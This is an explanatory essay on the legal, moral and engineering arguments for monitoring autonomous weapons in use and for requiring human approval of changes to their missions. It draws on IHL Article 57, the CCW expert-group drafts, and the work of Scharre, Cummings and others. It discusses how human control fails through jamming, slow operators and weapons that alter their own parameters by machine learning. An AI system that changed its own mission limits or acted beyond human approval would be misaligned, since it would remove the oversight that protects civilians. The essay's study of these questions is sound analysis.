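# Monitoring Autonomous Weapons in Use and Approving Changes to Their Missions

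## What is supervised: the weapon, its mission parameters and the people responsible

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can identify, select and attack targets without further human action. One example is the US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that detects incoming missiles and aircraft and fires at them with no input from its crew. It entered service in 1980, and more than twenty other states have adopted it. Armed forces have mostly used such weapons against targets like missiles and military aircraft, in places with few civilians. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, expects that to change as machine learning makes it possible to recognise more kinds of target in busier surroundings.

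People who launch an autonomous weapon make assumptions about how well it works, where it will be and what it may attack. Any of these assumptions can become false after launch. Two duties would address this problem, though both are open to dispute. The first is to keep checking, while the weapon is in use, that it still works and that its users can still direct it. The second is to get a person's approval before its mission changes substantially. Much of the debate is about international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, but a good deal of it is about engineering and what people monitoring screens can realistically do.

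### The weapon

The closest thing to an agreed definition is in paragraph 25 of a report adopted by consensus on 4 September 2026 by the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons, which meets in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). It covers a combination of weapons and technological components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with loss of life as the result, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The lawyer Aurel Sari examines the paragraph in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). The wording is not binding so far, as the Geneva talks of November 2026 ended without binding rules (Foulkes, *Killer robots*, 2026).

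Shortly before the adoption, according to a machine-generated United Nations transcript, the CCW expert group's chair put on record that coverage depends on what a weapon is "capable" of, and that the group had considered and not adopted proposals based on a system's purpose or primary function. So a weapon with an autonomous mode counts even if its crew has never switched that mode on. US policy differs slightly. The Congressional Research Service (2024) notes that the definitions in the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 rest on the operator's role rather than on technical sophistication. The directive also classes weapons as semi-autonomous if their users intend them to engage only targets that an operator has selected. An aircraft with an unused autonomous mode might therefore be semi-autonomous under the directive and still fall under paragraph 25 of the Geneva text.

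The crew of a remotely piloted aircraft may sit thousands of kilometres away, and software may do nearly all the flying, but a person still picks the particular vehicle or building and releases the weapon. With an autonomous weapon, the person picks a category of target, and the machine finds members of it by comparing sensor readings with a target profile. *Target profiles* (2020), a paper from the disarmament organisation Article 36, defines such a profile as the conditions under which a system applies force.

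Some older munitions are borderline cases. The think tank CNAS (2021) describes a US Army missile designed to carry six submunitions up to 190 miles and release them over a group of armoured vehicles that a person had chosen. Each submunition then selected its own vehicle within the group. On the chair's reading, a particular formation that the attackers have identified is a "specific group of targets", and a weapon that can attack only such a group seems to fall outside the characterisation. The characterisation does cover weapons that select for themselves which members of a whole class to attack.

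### An invented patrol

In a hypothetical mission, a patrol of uncrewed aircraft flies over an area 10 km by 10 km. The aircraft may attack only radar vehicles, meaning trucks or tracked vehicles that carry the radar of an enemy air-defence unit. They may make at most four attacks in total, all within a two-hour period. At launch, nobody knows whether the area contains any radar vehicles or where they are.

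The nearest real weapon is the Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries. Before launch, its users load an area and a library of radar signatures. The Harpy circles over the area, compares each emission it picks up with the library and dives on a match. If the radar goes silent before impact, it breaks off. According to Sari, people decide in advance that hostile air-defence radars are lawful targets, which signatures represent them and how close a match must be. The searching, the matching and the decision that a particular emitter is one of those radars all happen on board.

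The patrol is deliberately an easy case. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) distinguishes objects that are military by nature, such as military radars, from objects that become military only through their purpose, use or location. One of the latter is a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying passengers. A weapon sent to attack the bus may well arrive after it has returned to civilian use, but a truck carrying an air-defence radar is unlikely to become civilian within two hours. If even this patrol needs supervision, the case for supervising most others is stronger.

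### Where the human stands

Writers on these weapons usually distinguish three arrangements. The patrol could fly under any of them and would be an autonomous weapon in each case, because paragraph 25 defines such weapons by their capability.

When a human approves each attack ("in the loop"), an aircraft that finds a match keeps circling and sends its readings to the operator, who answers yes or no. This requires a working radio link and takes time, so a radar that transmits for one minute may be silent before the answer arrives. The operator must also judge the match carefully. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can lead operators to approve attacks by reflex.

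When a human is "on the loop", watching the weapon and able to stop it, the aircraft attacks unless the operator intervenes within, say, twenty seconds of a warning. A broken link, which would prevent an attack under case-by-case approval, here leaves nobody able to stop one, unless the designers have made the aircraft hold fire whenever the link drops.

When a human only sets the mission beforehand ("out of the loop"), they control the weapon through the mission's limits. They may have no link to the weapon, because the enemy jams it or a transmission would give the aircraft away. Some supervision is still possible. Engineers can fit a run-time monitor, software or hardware that checks the weapon while it operates and warns a person or triggers a safe response such as flying home. People can also study the flight's records before they allow the next flight.

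These describe how a weapon is being used, and a single flight can change from one to another in a few minutes. For example, an operator may be watching a patrol when it takes off but be unable to watch it once the radio fails.

### Mission parameters, and three ways to change them

Mission parameters are the limits that people set for one use of the weapon: target types, area, duration, number of attacks, and conditions for stopping. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a superseded draft from the CCW expert group, grouped target types, duration, geographical scope and number of engagements as ways to limit an operation, and treated timely deactivation as a separate measure. Suppose the patrol aircraft must stop at the end of the two hours, after the fourth attack, when the operator recalls them, or when they can no longer determine their own position.

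The commander can change these limits by adding an hour, shifting the box or adding missile launchers to the target list. Each change requires an order, so it is at least visible, but a change that looks small can have a large effect. Moving each side of a 10 km by 10 km box out by one kilometre increases its area from 100 to 144 square kilometres. Shifting the original box 5 km east adds no area but puts half of it over ground that nobody has examined.

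A weapon can also alter its mission parameters itself. A pursuit routine might take an aircraft outside its permitted area as it follows a vehicle, or a learning program might add target signatures to the library in flight. In the December 2025 draft, the experts wanted states to ensure that a system cannot significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". Sari discusses the SPICE-250, a guided munition that, according to its maker, Rafael, learns the characteristics of a target type before the strike. If such a weapon adjusted its own target profiles or its threshold for a match, it would be harder to tell whether it was applying a human's legal judgement or changing it. Türkiye said, in the same United Nations transcript, that it understood the text to still allow autonomous functions, such as navigation and self-protection,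 within parameters that a human has already authorised.

A software update can also change how the weapon applies its limits, even if the written limits stay the same. The order might still specify radar vehicles, the same box, two hours and four attacks, but if the new version accepts weaker matches, the weapon could now classify a weather radar on a trailer as a radar vehicle. A commander who compares today's order with yesterday's would find no difference. In his post for EJIL: Talk!, Sari points out that paragraph 25 can cover a loose network of sensors and processors whose roles shift from one engagement to the next. On that reading, new software in a ground station could change the weapon without any change to the aircraft.

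A change is substantial when the earlier human approval no longer covers what the weapon may do. Bringing the patrol home early is not substantial. Adding missile launchers plainly is, and the extra hour probably is too, because the commander's information about the box was good for only two hours. If a column of refugees walks into the box, the approval loses its basis even though the parameters and software have not changed. No rule about changes can catch this, so only someone who is still watching can deal with it.

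### Reliability, usability and predictability

Whoever monitors a weapon should look at whether its targeting functions are predictable and reliable and whether its interface is understandable. A weapon can lack one of these properties while having the others. According to the ICRC, the experts' draft report of July 2026 contained a requirement that the functions of identifying, selecting and engaging targets be adequately predictable and reliable. The December 2025 draft also had a provision on understandable interfaces, and the US directive, as quoted by the Congressional Research Service, requires an interface "readily understandable to trained operators".

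Reliability is the probability that the weapon does what its users intend, for a stated time and under stated conditions. The weapon's operating envelope is the range of conditions for which people have tested and approved it. A reliability figure measured within this envelope is of little use outside it. Suppose that the engine of a patrol aircraft cuts out on one flight in ten. The ground display shows the failure at once, and the aircraft always glides to a ditching point that the operator chose before launch. The aircraft is unreliable, but everybody understands the failure and can predict what will follow.

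Usability is how well users can understand the weapon's state, direct it and stop it under real working conditions. Aircraft could hit the right vehicles and behave exactly as the manual describes, but still have a recall command three menus deep. A rested engineer in an office might find the command in eight seconds, while an operator watching two other displays at four in the morning might need forty. If the dive takes twenty seconds, an operator who starts looking for the command when it begins will be too late to stop the strike.

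Predictability is how far a weapon's users can foresee what it will do and with what effects. Suppose the box contains six enemy radar vehicles, five in open fields and one beside a clinic. The controls work well, and the aircraft attack four vehicles, as the order allows, all of them proper targets. But the choice among the six depends on which radars transmit first, so nobody could have told the commander whether the aircraft would attack the one beside the clinic. A test that counted only correct hits would not reveal this unpredictability.

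### The supervisors

A supervisor is any person with a duty to watch a deployed weapon or approve changes to its mission. The duty rarely rests with one person. In NATO's procedure for planned attacks, as Sari describes it, legal advisers help ensure that the targets under development are lawful, the joint force commander approves a list of priority targets, and the unit that carries out the attack must positively identify each target just before striking. On the patrol, the weapon identifies the targets itself. The operator watches it do so, and identifies targets only when the arrangement calls for approval of each attack.

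The division of work below is one plausible version for the patrol. Armed forces differ in the details.

| Supervisor | Before the mission | During the mission | After the mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Sees the loaded box, clock and target list; can refuse to launch on a fault | Sees position, fuel, warnings and link quality; can recall the aircraft or stop an attack while the link holds | Reports what the display showed and what he or she did |
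| Commander | Sees intelligence on the box and a summary of the tests; sets the limits and approves the launch | Sees what the operator and other units report; can end the mission or order a change | Compares the result with the intention; decides whether to fly again |
| Maintenance and software staff | See fault histories and software versions; can ground an aircraft | See little unless the aircraft transmit diagnostic data; can advise | Read the full records, trace faults and propose updates |
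| Legal adviser | Sees the target category and the estimate of civilian harm; advises the commander | Sees only what the commander passes on; advises on a proposed change | Examines incidents; advises whether an update calls for a new weapons review |

A weapons review is a state's legal examination of whether a new or modified weapon can be used lawfully. It covers the weapon in general, whereas a commander approves a specific flight over a specific area.

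During the two hours, knowledge and authority are split among several people. The operator can see that an aircraft's navigation is drifting but may not know that refugees are on the road below. The commander may hear about the refugees from another unit but can act only through the operator. The software engineer who could tell a harmless warning from a serious one may be asleep on another continent. So the rule that "a human supervises" does not ensure that the right person will hear of a problem in time.

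### What the approval takes for granted

When the commander approves the patrol, the approval rests on at least these assumptions:

- The signatures in the library belong to enemy air-defence radars, and no civilian or friendly radar in the box resembles them closely enough to match.
- The estimate of who lives, works and travels in those 100 square kilometres stays roughly right for two hours, and the expected civilian harm is acceptable for any four radar vehicles the aircraft might find there.
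- Weather, terrain and enemy jamming stay inside the operating envelope.
- The aircraft carry the software version that the testers tested.
- Each aircraft can fix its own position well enough to respect the edge of the box.
- The aircraft can share a running count of attacks. If they lose contact with one another, each may go on attacking as though the others had not, and the limit of four fails, unless the planners have given every aircraft its own quota.
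- The operator's link and controls work well enough to stop an attack, if the commander chose an arrangement that depends on them.
- The military situation does not change: no ceasefire begins, and friendly troops do not capture one of the radars and drive it away with the set still on.

An on-board run-time monitor can check some of these, such as position, software version and perhaps jamming. It may not be able to check the estimate of civilians or the state of the war, because evidence that either has changed will usually reach a headquarters first and may never come within range of the aircraft's sensors.

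## The legal, moral and safety arguments for continuing supervision

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, mostly determines whether the law requires someone to be ready to stop the patrol when refugees walk into its area. There are also moral and safety arguments for supervision, and some objections that weaken one argument don't affect the others.

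### The duty to cancel or suspend an attack

*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) describes a mission in April 1999 in which two American F-15E aircraft set out to destroy an early-warning radar in Serbia. They carried a missile that a crew member steers using video from its nose. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture sharpened and the crew saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer steered the missile into an empty field. The tape later showed a Serbian Orthodox church and no identifiable radar.

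Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack "if it becomes apparent" that the target is not military, that it has special protection, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The ICRC's online casebook also lists this duty as customary law, so it binds states that never joined the Protocol, such as the United States.

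The argument for monitoring an autonomous weapon runs as follows:

1. Attackers must cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the attack would be unlawful.
2. The facts that make an attack unlawful can arise after launch.
3. Such facts become apparent only to someone who is receiving information about the target and its surroundings.
4. So attackers must keep someone informed, and able to stop the weapon, for as long as it may strike.

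The conclusion goes further than the premises, because "if it becomes apparent" might mean only that people must act on what they happen to learn, with no duty to seek information. Other parts of Article 57 give the conclusion more support. The first paragraph requires "constant care" to spare civilians in all military operations. Quéguiner (2006), in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, argues that this paragraph has legal force of its own and covers troop movements and manoeuvres as well as attacks. The second paragraph obliges planners to do everything feasible to verify a target, and Quéguiner adds that they must update their information if time passes between the decision and the attack. The Swedish organisation Diakonia similarly advises that the parties cannot rely only on earlier estimates of civilian harm.

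The best reply concerns the word "feasible", which the lawyers Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), in *Out of the Loop*, take to mean "practicable or practically possible" in the circumstances, including military ones. If the enemy is jamming the patrol, nobody can pass it an order, so failing to send one is not a breach. Schmitt and Thurnher also argue that an unwatched weapon is still subject to human judgement, which people exercise earlier, when they program its limits and above all when a commander orders it into a particular battle. Weapons that nobody can call back are also not new. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, observes that for most of the history of long-range weapons, people have regarded accidents with them as terrible but not immoral if those who fired had done their best with what they knew.

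A shell is in the air for about a minute, though, while the patrol searches for two hours. Schmitt and Thurnher accept that this difference matters. They write that the decision to use a weapon generally becomes less reasonable the longer it has been since a person last set its parameters, because studies of when people come and go in an area get out of date. Commanders who expect jamming should recognise that launch will probably be their last chance to exercise judgement.

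Article 57 does not require anyone to supervise a weapon once it is out of contact, but it does require more precautions beforehand: a shorter search, an area likely to stay empty, cautious limits on civilian harm, and the use of every sensor that would help to tell targets from civilians. Schmitt and Thurnher conclude that Article 57 also bars a commander from using an autonomous weapon if a human-controlled one would do less civilian harm without reducing the chance of success or putting its operator at significant risk. It seems to follow that a commander may not send aircraft without a recall link if aircraft with one are available, sending them would bring no military disadvantage, and the link would be expected to spare civilians.

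Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, argue that a state that lets a weapon operate without human supervision in an area full of civilians still owes those civilians a duty of care, but its agents can no longer influence events to fulfil it. This argument is persuasive when the designers left out a communications link, but less so when they included one and the enemy jammed it.

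### One strike or the whole mission

Much of Article 57 applies to "attacks", so it matters whether the patrol is one attack or up to four. Quéguiner describes an attack as an act of violence against the enemy, which fits a single dive better than two hours of circling. On this narrow reading each strike must pass the proportionality test by itself, whereas on a wider reading the whole patrol is one attack and the commander can weigh its total harm against its total benefit.

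Suppose the commander expects no civilian deaths from striking three of the radar vehicles and eight from striking the fourth, which is parked beside a clinic. Under the wide reading, the commander weighs eight deaths against the advantage of destroying all four radars. Under the narrow reading, the commander weighs them against destroying only the fourth, and might well find them excessive. The narrow reading is safer because the wide one would let an attacker make a bad strike acceptable by bundling it with good ones.

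The wide reading, which treats the whole patrol as a single attack, is stricter about monitoring because the duty to suspend the attack applies from launch to landing. On the narrow reading, the hours of searching are a military operation that requires constant care, and the people responsible must update their information before each strike. Both readings create some duty to stay informed where feasible. They differ mainly in how detailed the commander's assessment of the harm must be.

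### Why a substantial change needs a new judgement

A proportionality judgement compares the civilian harm an attacker expects with the expected military advantage. Both depend on the circumstances. Schmitt and Thurnher give the example of a command post where an attack would probably kill five civilians. Destroying it early in a war brings a greater advantage than destroying it when the enemy is already in disarray. Destroying a tank that is firing on friendly troops also brings a greater advantage than destroying one far from the front. A substantial change to the target type, area or time alters at least one side of the comparison. The commander's approval was based on the old comparison, so somebody has to make a new one.

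The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a paper for the CCW expert group, says that an attack on an authorised target can still be "unintended" if the facts change significantly between authorisation and strike, for instance because the parties have negotiated a ceasefire.

The new judgement governs what the weapon may do next, but it does not make the original approval unlawful in hindsight. The legality of that approval depends on what the attacker reasonably expected at the time. According to Schmitt and Thurnher, an attacker who reasonably expected five civilian deaths and unpredictably caused fifteen has not broken the rule, so long as five was not excessive.

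An obvious way around this is to word the original approval broadly, to cover any air-defence equipment anywhere in the province for a month. The extra hour, the shifted box and the added missile launchers would then all fall within the order, and none of them would count as a change.

Some changes to a mission can legitimately be approved in advance. A commander who has studied two areas can order the patrol to search the western one and, if it is empty, the eastern one. The switch needs no fresh approval because a person has already judged both places. Schmitt and Thurnher would similarly let programmers set a maximum level of civilian harm for each type of target. They think that harming one civilian to destroy an enemy tank would generally be reasonable in intense fighting, and that later weapons might raise the limit when they find a concentration of tanks. They insist that such limits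 be either very conservative or adjustable to the situation.

The order for a province and a month is different because it covers places and days that nobody has considered. To approve it honestly, a commander would have to find the harm acceptable in the worst case that the wording allows, such as a launcher in a crowded street in the fourth week. Most such orders would fail that test, or would need so many limits that they were no longer broad. Schmitt and Thurnher describe a procedure in which planners estimate civilian casualties from the weapon's precision and blast, the tactics, the nearby buildings and the likelihood that people are inside. The higher the estimate, the more senior the officer who must authorise the attack. An order for a whole province has no single estimate, so it is also hard to tell who should sign it.

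Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that if a person identifies a particular line of tanks and fires a salvo at it, the missiles can divide the tanks among themselves and still carry out that person's decision. They find a link missing between the person and the target when the British Brimstone missile searches a designated "kill box" for targets, although they call this a borderline case. An earlier version of Brimstone worked only in this autonomous mode, which was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan. In 2007 the Royal Air Force issued an urgent requirement to modify the missiles so that people could select targets by laser.

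The argument for renewed approval therefore still applies when orders are vague, but it gives no reason to reject detailed conditional orders. Whether a change is substantial depends on whether anybody has judged the new situation, which cannot be determined from the wording of the order.

### Two conditions for meaningful human control

In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control. The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the human reasons that matter in its situation, such as the presence of civilians. The tracing condition requires that the system's actions trace back to at least one designer or user who understands what it can do and their own moral responsibility for its actions.

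Devitt explains that they started from "guidance control", an idea from the literature on free will. A person has guidance control over an action if they can reason it through beforehand, can take moral considerations into account and change course because of them, and are using their own decision-making. Devitt illustrates control with two archers. The expert senses the wind changing and shoots during a lull. The novice wants to hit the bullseye just as much, but shoots rashly and cannot guide the arrow there.

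The moral case for supervision is that people ought to keep control over killing, which requires both tracking and tracing. During a mission, tracking can fail because a reason arises that the weapon cannot detect, and tracing can fail because a software update produces a weapon that nobody in charge understands. Somebody should therefore watch for these failures and be able to correct them.

But neither condition requires a person to be watching. If a weapon detected a child entering the target building and turned away, it would be responding to the right reason even if nobody were monitoring it. Devitt raises this case and suggests that machines may come to reason through many legal considerations faster and more comprehensively than people, which would be a reason to use them.

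That may be true of whatever the weapon can sense, but no camera on the aircraft will detect a ceasefire, and the weapon cannot respond to one unless someone relays the news. The tracking condition is therefore a reason for keeping a working channel from people to the weapon, but it doesn't settle whether a person or a program should watch the video. The tracing condition matters more for approving changes. A commander who understood last month's software well may know nothing about this month's. The condition fails unless someone who understands the new version takes responsibility for its use, even if that version makes fewer mistakes.

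### A different level of control for each kind of mission

Amoroso and Tamburrini want human control to stop a malfunction from becoming an attack on civilians, keep somebody legally accountable, and ensure that a moral agent makes the decisions about people's lives. They think no single standard can achieve all this for every weapon, so they adapt five levels of control from the roboticist Noel Sharkey.

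| Level | Division of work | Where Amoroso and Tamburrini would accept it |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | Normal rule |
| L2 | Software suggests targets and a person chooses | Normal rule |
| L3 | Software selects the target and a person must approve the attack | Planned attacks on known targets; settings such as deserts or the high seas with no civilians present |
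| L4 | Software selects and attacks, and a person can override it | Purely defensive systems such as Phalanx |
| L5 | Software selects and attacks with no further human involvement | Nowhere |

States would negotiate "if-then" rules that assign a level based on the mission, where it takes place and how the weapon works. Loitering, learning and swarming would each be a reason to assign L1 or L2.

Under this scheme, the patrol could not fly with an operator who can only stop it, because its attacks are offensive. Over empty desert, the operator might be allowed to approve each strike, though the patrol's loitering weighs against even that. Over inhabited country, the operator would have to choose every target. This demands much more than supervision and would rule out most offensive uses of the weapon's autonomy.

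The exception for missile defence is hard to reconcile with the three jobs. Amoroso and Tamburrini concede in a footnote that certain defensive functions may be too fast for people to follow. If so, the override does little to stop a malfunction in time and hardly puts a moral agent in charge of each shot. A more natural reason to tolerate Phalanx is that it normally fires at incoming missiles and shells, which have nobody aboard. That reason would also support tolerating some attacks on uncrewed equipment. Amoroso and Tamburrini list whether a target is crewed among the relevant factors, but they make no separate exception for uncrewed targets.

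### How much damage a failing weapon can do

Scharre's argument concerns safety rather than law or morality. He assumes that the weapon works properly under most conditions and considers what happens when it fails. He argues that some failures are inevitable in complex systems, and that the harm from a failure depends on how much the weapon can do before a person corrects it. If a weapon needs approval before each attack, people have a chance to stop it after the first mistake, but an unsupervised weapon may keep attacking until its ammunition runs out. So, other things being equal, removing the person raises the risk, even if failures are rare.

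He compares four weapons that could all use the same radar seeker. The HARM, an American anti-radar missile, flies for about four and a half minutes towards a known or likely radar, so a faulty seeker has little opportunity to find a wrong target. The Harpy searches for more than two and a half hours but can hit only one target. A hypothetical drone that asked permission before each shot would search widely, but it could fire only one missile at a wrong target before a person had to approve the next. The same drone without the permission step could stay in the air for 8 to 24 hours and fire every missile at wrong targets.

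A little arithmetic shows how these factors combine. Let *m* be the number of attacks a failing weapon can still make, *r* the rate at which it makes them, and *T* the time from the start of the failure until somebody corrects it. If *n* weapons share the flaw, the number of wrong attacks is at most

*n* × min(*m*, *rT*).

Suppose the patrol's software starts to accept weather radars as targets and makes a wrong attack every ten minutes. An operator who takes twenty minutes to notice and recall the aircraft would limit it to two wrong attacks, rather than the four it could make with nobody in contact before reaching the patrol's limit. Fifty patrols with the same software would make 100 wrong attacks with supervision and 200 without it. In practice supervision could prevent far more than 100, because the first operator to discover the flaw can warn the other forty-nine. Scharre stresses the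 danger of shared flaws. People make mistakes too, but thousands of people are very unlikely to make the same one in the same way.

*T* covers much more than the delay on the radio link, because operators also have to realise that something is wrong and work out what to do. Scharre gives the example of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators took eight minutes to discover that a valve in the emergency cooling system was closed. They took two hours and twenty minutes to discover that another valve was stuck open, by which time the patrol would have been over. Scharre also warns that a steering wheel gives an inattentive driver in a self-driving car at highway speed only "the illusion of control".

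The formula also suggests the main reply to Scharre, which is that planners can reduce *m* instead of *T*. A limit of four attacks caps the damage whether or not anyone is watching, and supervision adds very little for a single-use weapon with a short flight. But tight limits make a weapon less useful, and the weapon can still make every wrong attack that the limits allow. Supervision and tight limits can partly replace each other, so the case for supervision is strongest for weapons that carry many munitions, search for a long time or exist in large numbers.

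A second reply is that people cause failures too. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner that they believed was descending to attack them. As Schmitt and Thurnher point out, the ship's computers had correctly shown the airliner climbing. Supervisors can limit the damage from some failures, but they will make others more likely when they intervene wrongly. Scharre's argument does not show which effect is larger, which depends on the supervisors, their training and what their displays show.

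### Missile defence is too fast for a veto

Even a person paying perfect attention needs about half a second to see a problem and react, according to Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019). In that time a missile flying at 300 metres per second covers 150 metres, and deciding whether to intervene takes longer still. If several missiles approach a ship together, requiring a person to approve each defensive shot could result in the loss of the ship.

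This rules out any duty to approve or veto individual shots in missile defence, but crews still have the slower parts of the job. They can decide when to switch on the automatic mode, watch for approaching friendly aircraft, and switch the mode off after a bad engagement, as crews of the Patriot air-defence system did after shooting down friendly aircraft. The law on feasible precautions allows for this difference because it does not require a precaution that would leave the ship defenceless.

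Machines can also do some of the stopping that has to be fast. After the "flash crash" of May 2010, when the Dow Jones share index lost nearly 10 percent in minutes, American regulators introduced measures including automatic trading halts. Scharre notes that war has no regulator to impose such a pause, so armed forces would have to build their own. An automatic pause after two attacks, which only a person could lift, would suit the radar patrol but not a ship under attack from ten missiles.

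### An enemy can jam the link

A weapon can respond to jamming by holding fire when its link fails. Devitt imagines an uncrewed aircraft that normally identifies targets using its own camera, a human operator and separate intelligence. If it loses communications, the camera alone may not justify an attack, and the aircraft may have to withdraw. The drawback is that an enemy who knows this can protect radars with a jammer.

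Jamming does not always block all communication, however. Scharre points out that a drone could send an image of a target for approval over a relatively low-bandwidth link, perhaps to people in a nearby aircraft. But on some missions no link will work, and live monitoring cannot be a condition of every lawful use.

The duty to approve changes is easier to meet when the link is lost. If a commander approved the patrol on the understanding that an operator could stop it, losing the link is itself a substantial change, because the mission is now unsupervised and the commander may never have judged that acceptable. Since nobody can ask for approval over a dead link, the commander has to decide before launch what the aircraft should do without one. The order might allow ten more minutes of searching without contact before the aircraft returns, or the full two hours over ground where the commander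 is confident that no civilians will appear.

### Certification beforehand may do more

Cummings thinks the debate focuses on human control at the wrong stage, and that the most meaningful control is deciding in advance which targets to attack and under what conditions. People who decide late face time pressure, stress and too much information, and they make bad decisions. In 1994 two American fighter pilots over northern Iraq misidentified two US Army helicopters and shot them down, killing all 26 people aboard. One investigation counted 130 human errors behind the accident.

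She proposes two layers of certification. Senior people certify that a target is legitimate, and on what conditions. Separately, the makers and buyers prove by rigorous testing that the weapon can identify and engage such targets better than people would in similar circumstances. She thinks the Tomahawk cruise missile already qualifies when it attacks fixed, well-mapped targets. She argues that if a weapon could someday do as well against moving targets, armed forces would be obliged to use it.

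Her own example of a planning error shows both the appeal and the weakness of this view. In May 1999 an American satellite-guided bomb hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists. The intended target was a warehouse about 500 yards away, and the fault lay in the maps and the review of the target. An operator watching the bomb's guidance would have seen it working correctly. Careful work beforehand was therefore what mattered, but the certification by senior people that was meant to ensure it failed. Supervision did prevent harm elsewhere in the same war, when the Serbian church survived because someone was still watching.

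Cummings also conceded in 2019 that engineers did not know how to certify weapons that use machine learning to recognise moving or unexpected targets. That assessment is now seven years old. Better methods would strengthen her case, but they would not remove the need for supervision, because no test can rule out a later ceasefire. If people certify a target only on certain conditions, somebody has to check that those conditions still hold. Supervision also limits the damage when circumstances change or when a weapon fails despite certification, which only makes failure less likely. Good certification may leave supervisors little to do when the target is fixed and well mapped and the flight is short, but it leaves them a great deal to do on the patrol.

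### Supervisors who can only take the blame

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the phrase "moral crumple zone" for a person working alongside an automated system who takes the blame for an accident over which they had little control. This protects the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. With autonomous weapons, the worry is that having a supervisor makes an unsafe weapon seem acceptable, and that the supervisor is punished when it kills the wrong people.

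Three Mile Island shows how a person could end up in this position. A repair tag hid one of the indicator lights that the operators needed, and another light had failed. Some of their corrective actions were wrong in retrospect, but Scharre thinks it would be improper to call them human error, because the operators could not have known better. The United States' paper partly supports this worry, saying that an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve strikes exercises little if any judgement. It also says that people remain responsible for their decisions to use force, whatever weapon they use. An operator might worry that, together, these statements make them responsible for strikes they approved with little or no judgement.

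The law can spread blame for an attack beyond the last person in the chain. Quéguiner writes that a decision to attack involves as many levels of liability as the chain has links. Intelligence services answer for bad information, and those who plan and decide answer for incompetence or negligence. Manufacturers are harder to hold liable. Cummings reports that the United States indemnified makers of military weapons against accidents on the battlefield, and she wants that policy to end, especially for autonomous weapons. As long as such protection lasts, it is easier to blame the operator than the company that designed the display.

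This objection is a sound argument against nominal supervision, but not against supervision by people who have the information, time and authority to intervene. Amoroso and Tamburrini would include part of this in the design rules by requiring the weapon to give operators information they can understand and the reasons for what it is about to do. An operator who needs forty seconds to find the recall command during a twenty-second dive is not supervising that strike, and the people who approved the interface should be held responsible.

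## What international and national texts require

The diplomats who negotiated Article 57 in the 1970s were not thinking of weapons that choose their own targets. States have discussed rules for such weapons in Geneva for twelve years and have so far agreed on a set of elements with no legal force of its own. The most detailed rules on retesting a weapon, or on stopping it at the edge of its area, are national, and they are mostly instructions that a defence ministry gives its own staff and can waive or rewrite.

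### From rolling text to adopted report

In 2023 the CCW states told their expert group to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". An instrument can be a treaty or a political declaration, so states that wanted a treaty could work on the same document as states that opposed one. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, led it through a series of drafts known as the rolling text. In September 2025 Brazil told the group, on behalf of 42 countries, that the draft was already a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later, Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reported that more than 70 states held this position.

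The text changed repeatedly in its last year. The document list of the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2026), includes rolling texts from December 2025 and June 2026, a draft report of 7 July, further suggestions from the chair, a revised draft of 3 September and the final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. The measures for human control were in paragraph 36 of the July draft and paragraph 37 of the September draft, and they seem to have returned to paragraph 36 on the day of adoption. According to a machine-made United Nations (2026) transcript, the chair reserved these measures for a private session on the evening of 3 September, so the last circulated draft may differ from what the group adopted a day later.

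### Changes that the weapon makes to its own mission

The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS recommended that states ensure that mission parameters "cannot significantly be modified by the system without human intervention". Because the clause used "should", it would not have bound anyone. It was also part of an open-ended list of measures, so a government could claim to have secured human control in some other way.

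The word "cannot" makes the clause a rule about design. Engineers can show before launch that an aircraft has no means of widening its own search area or adding a target signature to its library. A state that builds in this restriction satisfies the clause even if nobody monitors the flight.

The draft had no measure of what is "significant". Acheson reported in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* (2026) that observers at an online consultation in January 2026 raised concerns about that word, and about machine learning and continuous updates. The radar patrol shows why they might worry. Suppose its software moves the 10 km by 10 km box 200 metres east every ten minutes. No single step looks significant, but after two hours the box has moved 2.4 km, and nearly a quarter of it is ground that nobody has assessed. The size of a change is also a poor guide to its consequences. Moving one edge of the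 box out by 300 metres adds only 3 percent to its area but may bring a clinic inside.

By 3 September the chair had changed the draft to use "material" throughout, telling delegations that terms such as "substantially" were unhelpfully ambiguous. Lawyers usually call a fact material if it could affect a decision. On that reading the 300-metre move is material, because a commander who knew about the clinic might have decided differently. This would be a better test than the size of the change, and it is close to asking whether the earlier approval still covers what the weapon may do. However, the chair described his changes to this sub-paragraph as mainly stylistic, so he may not have meant to introduce a new test.

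The words "by the system" leave out changes that people make, so the clause does not apply when a commander adds missile launchers to the target list, an operator adds an hour or an engineer loads new software. In its statement to the *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the campaigning organisation Human Rights Watch described the July version as an assurance that "only a human" can change the target and mission parameters. That is stricter on machines than the December wording because it has no threshold of significance, but it is no stricter on people, since any human may make the changes.

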